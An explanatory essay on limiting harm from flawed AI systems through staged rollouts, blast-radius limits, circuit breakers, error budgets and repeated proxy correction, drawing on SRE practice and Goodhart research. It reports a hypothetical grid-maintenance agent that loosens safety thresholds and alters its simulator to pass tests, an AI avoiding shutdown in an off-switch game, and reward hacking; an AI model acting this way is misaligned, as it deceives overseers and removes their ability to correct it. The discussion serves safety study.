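# Staged rollouts, blast-radius limits and circuit breakers: containing harm from AI systems before people can correct them

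## Correction lag and how harm accumulates during it

Staged rollouts, blast-radius limits and circuit breakers are ways to limit the damage an AI system does between when it starts to go wrong and when people correct it. In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new version to a small share of users and checks the results before each increase. A blast-radius limit caps the damage one fault can do, for example by restricting what a single system can spend, delete or send. A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Software companies routinely release in stages, and stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, but it is less clear whether the same methods work on a system that is optimizing for a goal.

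The need for these safeguards starts with how people tell AI systems what to do. People often cannot measure what they want, so they give the system a measurable proxy instead. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of test scores as a proxy for education and step counts as a proxy for health. A proxy may track the goal well enough at first, but measures tend to stop tracking the goal once people or machines optimize them. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

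YouTube's video recommendations are an everyday example. In its early years, the company treated a click as a strong sign that a viewer would find a video satisfying. By its own account, it learned in 2011 that a click did not mean the viewer had watched the video. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights would click on a title that promised match footage, find a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and click on the next video. In 2012 the company added watch time to the system, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers for ratings of one to five stars and counted as valuable only the time spent on videos that earned four or five. Not everyone fills in a survey, so a machine learning model predicts the missing ratings. Viewers may also be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth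 is flat, so the company turned to human evaluators, whose judgments train a system that demotes such videos.

This history supports the optimistic view that a proxy that drifts from its goal need not end in catastrophe, because people notice the divergence and repair the measure. AI developers hold a similar view. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, a policy the company calls iterative deployment. From outside the industry, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* advocates resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. The view also has some theoretical support. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves people worse off, and that updating the proxy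 over time can help.

Some pessimists partly agree. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) expects people to overcome such problems "for a while" by recognizing them, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. He expects this to stop working once systems become too complex for humans to reason about, because the repairs will then also depend on trial and error aimed at some easily measured objective.

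Even if every repair succeeds, harm accrues before each one, which weakens the optimistic argument. YouTube's tennis fan lost a few minutes, but a system that gives medical advice or moves money can do much more harm before it is repaired. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete. He wrote that anyone using such a machine had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire.

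Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt on an enormous stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is no cleverer than its owner and its off switch works, but the switch is of little use because the owner doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles and motor nerves cannot stand up because he cannot feel what position he is in.

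### The parts of the lag

Correction lag is the time from when a fault starts doing harm until the harm stops. Suppose an AI assistant handles 10 million conversations a day, and the current version harms a user in 1 of every 100,000, or about 100 a day. The developer trains a new version that scores better on the company's satisfaction measure but harms a user in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. On Monday morning, the developer releases the new version to everyone.

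The harm begins on Monday morning, before anybody knows about it. The gap between onset and detection is easy to undercount if the clock starts at the first complaint. In site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping online services running, time to detect starts when the impact does. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* measures it until an operator can see the incident. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a Google guide to estimating such risks, measures it until a person knows of the problem and includes every delay on the way. If a logging system takes five minutes to process its data, every alert that relies on it comes five minutes late. Noisy alerts that overload the staff might add another half hour.

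Those delays apply to a service whose failures produce error codes. A harmful answer from an assistant looks like any other conversation until somebody reads it or a user complains, so a delay of days is more plausible than one of minutes. Even for ordinary software, Sachto's sample risks include a release that breaks a small set of requests and goes unnoticed for a day. If the assistant's developer recognizes a pattern on Wednesday morning, the new version will already have harmed about 2,000 people.

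Next, somebody has to decide whether to act. Sachto's guide includes this step in time to repair, which runs from when a person sees the alert until users are happy again. For an AI product, the decision is worth counting separately because staff may disagree about whether the behavior is a fault at all, and the version in question may be popular. If the argument lasts until Thursday evening, another 1,500 harms will occur.

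The next step is to pause the feature or system, which stops it without yet replacing it, or to roll it back to the previous version. Automation shortens this step but, as Sachto points out, does not remove it, since even an automatic switch needs time to take effect. In this example, the step takes half a day and adds 500 harms, bringing the total to 4,000 by Friday morning, four days after release.

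Whether the last steps, repair and redeployment, add to the lag depends on whether the faulty version is still running. If the developer has rolled back, the repair can take another ten days without the fault doing more harm, because users are talking to the old version. Sachto therefore recommends rolling back a bad release over rushing out a patched one, since users neither know nor care that the root cause is still there. If the developer has no earlier version to return to and leaves the faulty one running, the ten days count in full and the total reaches 14,000. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on partial deployment, describes the same problem in a web service, where engineers who cannot roll back must find the defect, patch it and redeploy while users are still hitting errors.

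A repaired version may have new faults, so redeployment can start another period in which harm accumulates before people correct it. YouTube planned for this when it set out to demote borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules. The change at first affected a very small set of videos in the United States, and the company intended to extend it to more countries as its systems became more accurate.

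OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company had opened to limited internal use. Staff observed failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. It then built new evaluations and monitoring based on those failures and restored limited access. The case is good evidence that a developer can correct failures during a limited rollout, but the company learned of these failures from use. A fault found this way does harm in the same uses that reveal it, so the practical question is how few uses are enough to find it.

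### The harm identity

The arithmetic behind the example is a single multiplication:

harm = harm rate per use × uses per day × days

For the assistant at full release, this is 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 × 4, or 4,000 harms. If the developer had sent only 1% of traffic to the new version, there would have been 100,000 uses and 10 harms a day, or 40 harms over the four days. About 400 of the 4,000 harms, and 4 of the 40, would have happened under the old version anyway, so the new version added about 3,600 harms at full release and would have added about 36 at 1% of traffic.

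Reliability engineers have used a similar formula for years. In *Know thy enemy*, a post for Google's cloud customers, Brown estimates the expected yearly loss from a risk by adding the time to detect and the time to repair, then multiplying the sum by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected. A fault that takes 30 minutes to detect and 60 to repair, recurs every 90 days and affects a fifth of users causes the equivalent of about 73 minutes of full outage a year. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, lists duration, impact and frequency as the corresponding quantities to reduce. The harm identity omits frequency because it covers one fault at a time, and it counts harmful events, whereas Brown counts minutes.

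Each containment method acts mainly on one factor. Staging reduces exposure, the number of uses that the faulty version reaches. The small group that receives a new version first is called the canary. *Canarying Releases* gives a software example in which the canary receives 5% of traffic and a defect makes 20% of its requests fail. The overall error rate is then 1%, in direct proportion to the traffic exposed.

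Hard limits restrict what each system can do. They are enforced outside the system and block actions before they take effect. Some lower the harm rate, as when a filter stops an assistant from sending a message. Others make each harm smaller without changing the rate. For example, a $100 spending cap limits what each of an agent's bad purchases costs but doesn't make them rarer. Capturing this requires another factor in the identity, the average damage per harm, which is one in the running example.

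Circuit breakers shorten the time between detection and pause by replacing the slow human steps with a rule. On a stock exchange, a circuit breaker is a trading halt triggered by a sharp price move. In software engineering, it is a pattern in which a program stops calling a component that keeps failing. AI researchers also use the name for a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when the model starts to produce harmful output. This section does not cover that method, which changes the model itself.

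The effects on the running example look like this, if a hard limit blocks half of the harmful actions and a circuit breaker stops the new version after six hours:

| Containment | Harm rate per use | Uses per day of the new version | Days | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 4 | 4,000 |
| Release to 1% of traffic | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 4 | 40 |
| Hard limit | 1 in 20,000 | 10 million | 4 | 2,000 |
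| Circuit breaker | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 0.25 | 250 |
| All of these | 1 in 20,000 | 100,000 | 0.25 | about 1 |

The last row is too optimistic, because the factors are not independent. A circuit breaker needs a signal to trip it, and one harm in six hours is a very weak one. Staging reduces the evidence of harm in the same proportion as the harm itself. With 1% of traffic on the new version, harms across the whole service rise from 100 a day to 109, which a busy team could easily mistake for random variation. In Google's own example, the canary's errors were barely visible in the overall traffic and became clear only when engineers split the figures by version. Google's model assumes that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one, which is doubtful for rare harms. Still, the margin is wide, since at 10 harms a day the lag would have to reach 400 days before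 the small release did as much damage as four days of the full one.

All of these figures are rough. Brown advises aiming for estimates within an order of magnitude and warns readers not to mistake a concrete number for an exact one. The number of days is the least reliable input. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, uses simulations to argue that average recovery times are a poor basis for decisions about incidents. An average can mislead when lags vary widely. If nine incidents have lags of one day and a tenth has a lag of 31 days, the average is four days, which describes none of them.

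The identity also rests on assumptions that suit a web server better than an AI system. One is that harms are independent events, but many copies of one model can fail together. Another is that harms are reversible, or at least that people can add them up and compensate for them afterwards, but some are, in Wiener's word, "irrevocable". A third is that somebody can see the harms. Neth considers a cautious strategy of optimizing a proxy, stopping when things get worse and then building a better proxy, and finds it plausible for AI. But the strategy requires knowing whether things are getting worse, which is hard when the effects come late or fall on something nobody measures.

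The remaining assumption is that the harm rate stays steady. An ordinary software bug tends to make about the same share of requests fail each day. But if a system keeps optimizing its proxy after release, its harm rate may rise, because further optimization can widen the gap between the proxy and the goal. If the new assistant's harm rate doubled every day from the same starting point, the four days would produce 15,000 harms instead of 4,000, with 8,000 of them on the last day.

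## When repeated correction of a proxy is enough: a formal condition

When a system keeps optimizing its proxy after release, people can keep damage from building up only if they correct the proxy often enough. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematical model, how often is enough depends on how fast the system changes the world.

### A model of an incomplete proxy

In the model, L attributes describe the state of the world. People's utility, a single number for how good a state is, rises with every attribute. Resources are finite, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. People give an optimizer, called the robot, a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, so that the proxy keeps rising toward the highest value that resources allow.

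The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

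Suppose the service starts with a chronological feed that scores 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement, 6 for diversity and 6.63 for well-being. The squares of these scores add up to 100, and utility is 18.63. The best possible utility is 20, with a score of 5 for everything. The robot raises revenue and engagement by using up attention that had supported diversity and well-being. At first this helps, because the service had too little revenue and engagement. If the robot always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, utility climbs to 19.87, then falls while the proxy is still rising. Utility ends at 14.14, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero.

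Theorem 2 shows that this fall does not depend on the particular numbers. Under two conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes people below any given level of utility, however low, whatever algorithm the robot uses. The first condition is that the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as a given level is always compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The recommender example does not meet the second condition because its attributes cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at about a quarter of the starting utility.

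The compactness condition is plausible wherever returns diminish. The authors define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in utility per unit of the shared resource spent on it. In the example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value, which at the start is 0.25 for revenue, 0.125 for engagement, 0.083 for diversity and 0.075 for well-being. As the robot increases revenue, each further unit of attention spent on it adds less utility, while each unit taken from the shrinking attributes reduces utility by more.

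### Correcting the proxy in time

The authors then let people intervene at regular intervals. Each time, people look at the state of the world and either send a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the robot off.

Repeated correction does not help if the robot can be wasteful. A wasteful robot might destroy an enormous amount of well-being for a little extra revenue, and the proxy would still go up. However short the interval between corrections, some wasteful robot can do more harm than good within it. By Proposition 3, people who want the best worst-case outcome should switch the robot off at once, even though they then gain nothing from it.

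Theorem 3 therefore assumes an efficient robot, one that never changes any attribute more than it needs to for a given gain in the proxy. The robot can still sacrifice well-being, but all the resources this frees go into revenue or engagement. Under this assumption, if the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility, as long as the world stays within some neighborhood of its starting state. In the proof, the benefit of shifting resources toward more sensitive attributes grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with the square of that distance, so the benefit is larger close to the start.

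Revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivities at the start of the example, so the designers chose the right proxy but were wrong to keep it.

Proposition 4 turns this into a condition on timing. Improvement is guaranteed if

maximum speed × time between corrections

is smaller than the distance from the current state to the edge of the neighborhood. In the example, the nearest state in which engagement is no longer more sensitive than diversity lies about 1.41 units away. If the robot moves the world by at most one unit a week, a correction every nine days is enough. At ten units a week, people have less than a day.

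The table shows the robot's most direct route with and without corrections. In the corrected case, when engagement equals diversity, people change the proxy so that the robot raises only revenue. The figures are rounded.

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6.63 | 18.63 |
| Original proxy, at its best | 4.26 | 5.81 | 4.65 | 5.14 | 19.87 |
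| Original proxy, at the end | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |
| People change the proxy | 3.48 | 5.22 | 5.22 | 5.77 | 19.70 |
| People switch the robot off | 4.87 | 4.87 | 4.87 | 5.38 | 19.98 |

The guarantee fails in the last row because three attributes have equal sensitivity and the proxy can include only two, though by then almost nothing is left to gain. The neighborhood also shrinks as the attributes approach this tie, so an interval between checks that was short enough at the start becomes too long. People then have to check more often, slow the robot down or stop a little early.

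The condition is conservative, since it allows for movement in the worst direction. On the direct route, at one unit a week, utility rises for three and a half weeks and takes seven to fall back to its starting level. But the model assumes that corrections take effect immediately, so in practice the interval has to include the correction lag. A company that reviews its recommender every week and needs another four days to act leaves the system running uncorrected for eleven days, slightly longer than the guarantee covers.

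Requiring the robot to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are helps further, because every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. Proposition 5 combines this restriction with regular corrections. At each correction, people let the robot trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one. Starting from the same feed, one such trade between revenue and well-being brings utility to 19.80, and a second between engagement and diversity brings it to 19.996. The authors prove that the process converges to the best possible state, but acknowledge that keeping a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant is hard.

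### Where the assumptions are weak

The guarantee requires people to see the true state of all four attributes, including well-being, which the designers left out because they could hardly measure it. People must also notice when well-being has become scarce enough to matter more than revenue, and real monitoring may not let them. The system can make this harder. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that cause them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid's managers see fewer outages and good test results while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

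Efficiency is an even stronger assumption. A recommender could promote a false health rumor that badly harms a community for a few extra clicks. Its proxy would not penalize this, and Proposition 3 applies to such systems.

Speed is easier to control. Circuit breakers shorten the interval, and staged rollouts reduce speed because a new version that receives 1% of traffic moves the whole service only about a hundredth as far as a full release would.

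The off signal must also keep working. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study an AI and a human who share a goal but have different information. They find that in optimal play the AI sometimes avoids shutdown, even when it is assisting a perfectly rational human. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. Avoiding shutdown serves the shared goal in this game, so the result does not show that such an AI is harmful. But an AI that avoided shutdown while pursuing a flawed proxy would remove the correction that the guarantee depends on.

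An experiment with language models suggests how well repeated correction works when people can judge the results. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict human preferences and the language model then learns to score well on it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this process four times, collecting new preferences on the latest model's answers each round. They used a much larger reward model in place of human raters, so they could compare the proxy's score with the "true" score.

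The gap between the proxy score and the true score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the true score turned negative once training had moved the model far from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at that distance, provided that each round restarted from the original model. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

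When the researchers instead continued from the latest model, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, so training on a better proxy did not undo the effects of training on the worse one. Developers can go back to an earlier model, but they cannot always reverse the effects that a deployed model has already had on the world.

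Developers can correct a flawed proxy while keeping the parts that work. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that learns a correction from human comparisons and adds it to the existing reward. The method keeps the correction close to zero where the proxy already ranks two courses of action as people do, and mainly lowers the reward for the worse one where the proxy ranks them wrongly. It too depends on people being able to tell which course of action is better.

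### When a small step does great harm

In the model, utility changes smoothly with the attributes, so a small enough change in them cannot do great harm. Developers usually limit something else, such as how often they update a system or how much training changes its behavior. Whether those limits also contain the harm depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy as the goal plus an error and examines what happens to the goal when someone accepts only options with very high proxy scores. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving as the required score rises. For example, if the two are independent and the error has half the variance of the goal, the goal accounts for about two thirds of a very high score on average.

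When the error is heavy-tailed, the opposite can happen. In the authors' example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and the goal's average falls toward zero, its minimum, as the required score rises. If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², the goal averages 1 without selection but about 1/400 among options that score above 20. The tail does not have to be especially heavy, and in this example a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

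An earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), simulated a recommender whose users become attached to whatever they have already watched. The proxy underestimated how quickly this happens, but across 100,000 candidate versions it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the best proxy score scored 986 on the true goal, less than 2% of the highest score, 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems. They also prove that the expected goal can fall without limit even if the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal, so a small average error does not rule out disaster.

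These results are about how strongly someone selects for the proxy, and do not cover time or speed. Still, a lot of selection can happen between two corrections. A developer who trains thousands of candidates and releases the one with the highest score has made only one update, but if the error is heavy-tailed, that update may lose most of what people value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is more relevant to step size. Developers often penalize a language model for moving away from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. The paper proves that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original and being no more useful. For example, if a model behaves normally except in one output in a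 million, which the reward model wrongly scores at a billion, its average reward rises by about 1,000.

This theorem shows only that the model may be no better than before, which is milder than the collapse in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example. Kwa and colleagues also found that the two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, though they warn that future sources of reward may not be. Together, these results mean that limiting speed alone does not limit harm, so developers also need to limit the damage that a single action can do.

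### Limiting optimization and capability

Another approach is to stop optimizing the proxy before further optimization worsens performance on the real goal. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran about 30,000 experiments in small simulated environments and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They also derived a stopping rule that provably prevents the fall if the developer knows an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from the true reward. The rule worked in every case but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developer's limit is wrong, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

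Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that developers of general-purpose AI can have such knowledge. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so these systems need a principled limit on optimization. This is a serious objection to choosing a stopping point beforehand. It is a weaker objection to repeated correction, because people don't need to know the breaking point in advance if they can recognize it when they reach it. But repeated correction then depends more heavily on the assumption that people see the true state of the world.

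In a March 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues examine what happens without corrections. They study objectives that score only outcomes and that people set before the system starts to learn about its environment. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which can be no higher than what people would get from an AI that knows nothing about the world. Such an AI would be useless but mostly harmless. They prove that a fully capable optimizer can avoid catastrophe only if the proxy contains at least a certain amount of information about what people want. This minimum is the product of two factors, one that grows as good outcomes become rarer and one that grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about.

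The authors expect the minimum to be prohibitively large. In their coding example, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the minimum depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01 (after adding half a standard deviation, as the theorem requires), and the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which would be no obstacle. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, although they extend it to groups of similar outcomes.

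Their result on limiting capability bears more directly on correction. They prove that even a proxy with very little information can leave people better off than an uninformed AI would, if the optimizer stays close enough to uninformed behavior. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. They call the result Goldilocks' Law because the right amount of capability brings a benefit, while too much brings catastrophe. The result supports limiting a system's power while its proxy is poor, but it proves only that a suitable limit and a suitable proxy exist, not how to find them in a real system.

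The authors also note that people can usually patch an objective against any particular failure once they have identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They expect a system whose objective people update continually to do better than one with a fixed objective, though they leave open the conditions under which such updates would prevent a catastrophe.

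## Deciding how much harm to tolerate

Before people can correct a flawed system, they have to decide that its behavior is bad enough to act on. Zero harm is an unworkable standard for the assistant in the running example, because even the old version harms about 100 users a day and the developer would have to switch it off for good. Google's reliability engineers have the same problem with ordinary failures. They agree in advance on how much failure to tolerate, and stop releasing new versions once a service reaches that limit.

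### Indicators, objectives and error budgets

The method starts with a service-level indicator (SLI), a measure of how well a service is working. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends dividing the number of good events by the number of all events, for example successful requests by total requests. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that indicator, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The error budget is the share of requests that can fail without missing the target, in this case 0.1%. A service that receives 3 million requests in the period can fail 3,000 of them, and an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

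Engineers also express the budget as time. Thirty days have 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% availability target allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure. If only a tenth of requests fail, the same budget lasts 432 minutes.

Google does not aim for 100% reliability. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, an improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one, and a user whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one. Most outages also follow a change to the service, so engineers could not improve a service if they had to prevent every failure. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls 100% the wrong target for basically everything except things like pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

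Burn rate is the speed at which a service uses its budget:

burn rate = actual failure rate ÷ permitted failure rate

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the period. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives these figures for a 99.9% objective over 30 days:

| Burn rate | Failed requests | Time until the budget is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 days |
| 2 | 1 in 500 | 15 days |
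| 10 | 1 in 100 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | all of them | 43 minutes |

Once a service has used up its error budget, the team freezes changes until the service has regained some of it or a new period begins. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* exempts urgent security fixes and fixes for whatever caused the errors. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), written for a mobile game, says that if one incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget, the team must write a review and commit to at least one top-priority repair. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do, the chief technology officer decides.

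Google adopted the method to settle a dispute between its product developers and its reliability engineers. Companies tend to judge developers on how fast they release and reliability engineers on how well the service runs. Google's *Introduction* bluntly states the developers' position as "We want to launch anything, any time, without hindrance", while the operations staff would rather change nothing that works. Agreeing on a limit lets the two groups have the argument before any particular launch is at stake; otherwise, the outcome may depend on who negotiates better. Developers who are close to the limit then have their own reason to test more, because exceeding it would block their next release. Google adds that this works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches.

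AI developers have much the same dispute. In the running example, 1,500 people were harmed while staff argued about whether to act. Agreeing beforehand on how much harm to tolerate would have shortened that argument, though staff could still have disagreed about which conversations counted as harmful.

### A budget for the assistant

Suppose the developer decides to tolerate 2 harms in every 100,000 conversations, an objective of 99.998%. At 10 million conversations a day, the budget is 200 harms a day, or 6,000 in 30 days. The old version causes 100 a day, a burn rate of 0.5. At full release, the new version causes 1,000 a day, a burn rate of 5, and uses up the full 30-day budget in six days.

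However, part of the budget has probably been used already. Google generally prefers a rolling window, which always covers the most recent weeks, to one that restarts each month. If the old version has been running for the past 30 days, it has used 3,000 of the 6,000 harms allowed. Each day of the new version then replaces a day of 100 harms with a day of 1,000, adding 900 to the total. The total passes 6,000 after three and a third days, on Thursday afternoon, only hours before the staff would have finished their discussion.

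Burn rate gives an earlier warning. As a starting point, Google suggests alerting an engineer immediately if a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in an hour or 5% in six hours (burn rates of 14.4 and 6). The new version's burn rate is 5, so neither alert would go off. A slower rule, a burn rate above 3 averaged over 24 hours, would catch it after about 13 hours, but it only opens a ticket for the next working day. Google chose these thresholds for services whose typical failure is an error message, and a developer worried about harm to people would need lower ones. They also work only if monitoring counts each failure as it happens, which is doubtful for harmful answers.

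A freeze alone would not help the assistant's users, because it blocks new versions but leaves the faulty one running. Google Cloud describes a scenario in which a slow regression exhausts a 30-day budget on day 20. Releases stop, but rolling back two weeks of daily changes is by then impractical, so the errors continue while engineers look for the cause. The assistant's developer should therefore roll back as well as freeze, preferably before the budget runs out. Even after a rollback on Friday, the four bad days would stay in the rolling window and keep the total above 6,000 for almost four weeks, which gives the developer a strong incentive to release carefully.

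### Harms that fit a budget and harms that do not

The method works well for wrong answers and needless refusals because they are common enough for reviewers to estimate their rate from a sample, each usually does limited damage, and users may reasonably accept a few more of them in return for a more useful assistant. If 1% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about 100 wrong answers but only about one of the new version's harms.

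AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives similar advice to companies that deploy AI agents. Its *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* calls for setting explicit thresholds for task accuracy and hallucination rate (how often a model makes things up) and blocking any release that fails them. It gives no figures, but recommends starting from the agent's current performance and tightening from there. Google is wary of basing targets on current performance because they may be needlessly strict. With harm, the greater danger is that current performance is already unacceptable and a target based on it makes it look normal.

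The budget also depends on a measure that can misrepresent the harm. Google's *Service Level Objectives* notes that an indicator is sometimes only a proxy for what engineers want to know. If the assistant's developer counts complaints, a version that flatters users into trusting bad advice could do more harm but draw fewer complaints, and so appear to use less of the budget.

Google does not treat all failures alike. *Embracing Risk* compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Engineers would fix the first problem quickly, but the second would justify taking the whole service down.

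Deaths and large irreversible losses are a clearer case. If each counts as one event among 6,000, a death uses no more of the budget than any other harm. Giving deaths more weight doesn't solve the problem. If one death counts as 1,000 ordinary harms, the budget allows an extra death in any month with 1,000 fewer ordinary harms, and few people would defend that trade.

Counting also comes too late for such harms. Google faces a similar problem with very strict reliability objectives. If a service must be available 99.999% of the month, a complete outage uses up the allowed downtime in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems have collected the data. The only defense is to design the service so that a complete outage is very unlikely, for example by sending each change to 1% of users first. Similarly, a developer that tolerates no deaths has already exceeded its limit when it counts the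 first one, so it has to rely on hard limits and small releases to prevent that death.

Developers can state a tolerance for catastrophic harm as a probability and a severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recommends that developers state the maximum risk they will accept in this form. For example, a developer might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which is an expected 0.1 deaths a year. It would have to support its estimate of the risk with tests and models before release, because ten years without an accident would be almost no evidence that the chance was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

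### Harm concentrated on a few people

A pooled budget can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of the assistant's conversations are with people in a mental health crisis, and 1 in 1,000 of those conversations causes harm, compared with 1 in 100,000 of the rest. That makes 100 harms a day in the small group and 99 among everyone else. The total of 199 is just within the budget of 200, but people in crisis face 100 times the risk, and the burn rate for their conversations alone is 50.

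Aggregate measurements can also hide problems in ordinary services. In an example from Google, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take 20 times as long, and an alert based on the average misses large changes among the slow ones. When engineers monitor several small services as a group, one may fail completely without registering as a significant event.

Pooling can also hide a bad version. The developer could send 11% of traffic to the new assistant indefinitely and never exceed the budget, at 199 harms a day. The burn rate for the new version's own conversations is 5 at any size of release, so the developer has to track that rate separately.

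The obvious remedy is to set separate objectives for different groups. In Google's example, paying customers get 99.99% availability and free users get 99.9%. A developer trying to limit harm would give the stricter target to the people with the most to lose, who may not be the ones who pay. It would also have to identify them, which is harder than checking a subscription. Google also suggests tracking how many individual customers receive service within the objective, but warns that the result is mostly luck for customers who make few requests. The assistant's harms are so rare that almost every user makes too few requests for this measure to be informative.

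### Does a budget make harm acceptable?

People usually expect to use up a budget, and Google encourages its teams to think this way. It treats the availability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", because a team whose service far exceeds its target has missed chances to add features. The company introduced planned outages for Chubby, an internal service so reliable that other teams had come to depend on it too heavily. By the same logic, if the old assistant causes 3,000 fewer harms a month than the budget allows, that difference would leave room for riskier releases.

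Developers should not apply this part of the method to harm. A user who sees an error message loses a little time and may later benefit from the features that faster releases bring, but someone who follows dangerous medical advice may get nothing in return. A developer can still keep the limit without treating a service that is safer than the limit requires as wasteful.

A broader objection is that nobody should set an acceptable number of injuries. The usual reply is that a tolerance exists whether or not anyone states it. A developer who knows that the old assistant harms 100 people a day and keeps it running has accepted those harms. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers who don't state their tolerances still set them through their choice of safeguards, which makes the tolerances hard for outsiders to examine. An explicit number also lets outsiders see when a company weakens its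 standards.

This is a good reason to state the tolerance, but it does not justify any particular number or determine who should choose it. At Google, product managers, developers and reliability engineers must all agree on an objective. For an AI system, people in these roles may not represent those it might harm, some of whom may never have used it. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers and found that none documented a process for setting risk tolerances. Almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance.

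### Published tolerances for AI behavior

Few developers or regulators have published numerical tolerances for how AI systems behave. xAI, the maker of Grok, did so in its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). Under the framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model's dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

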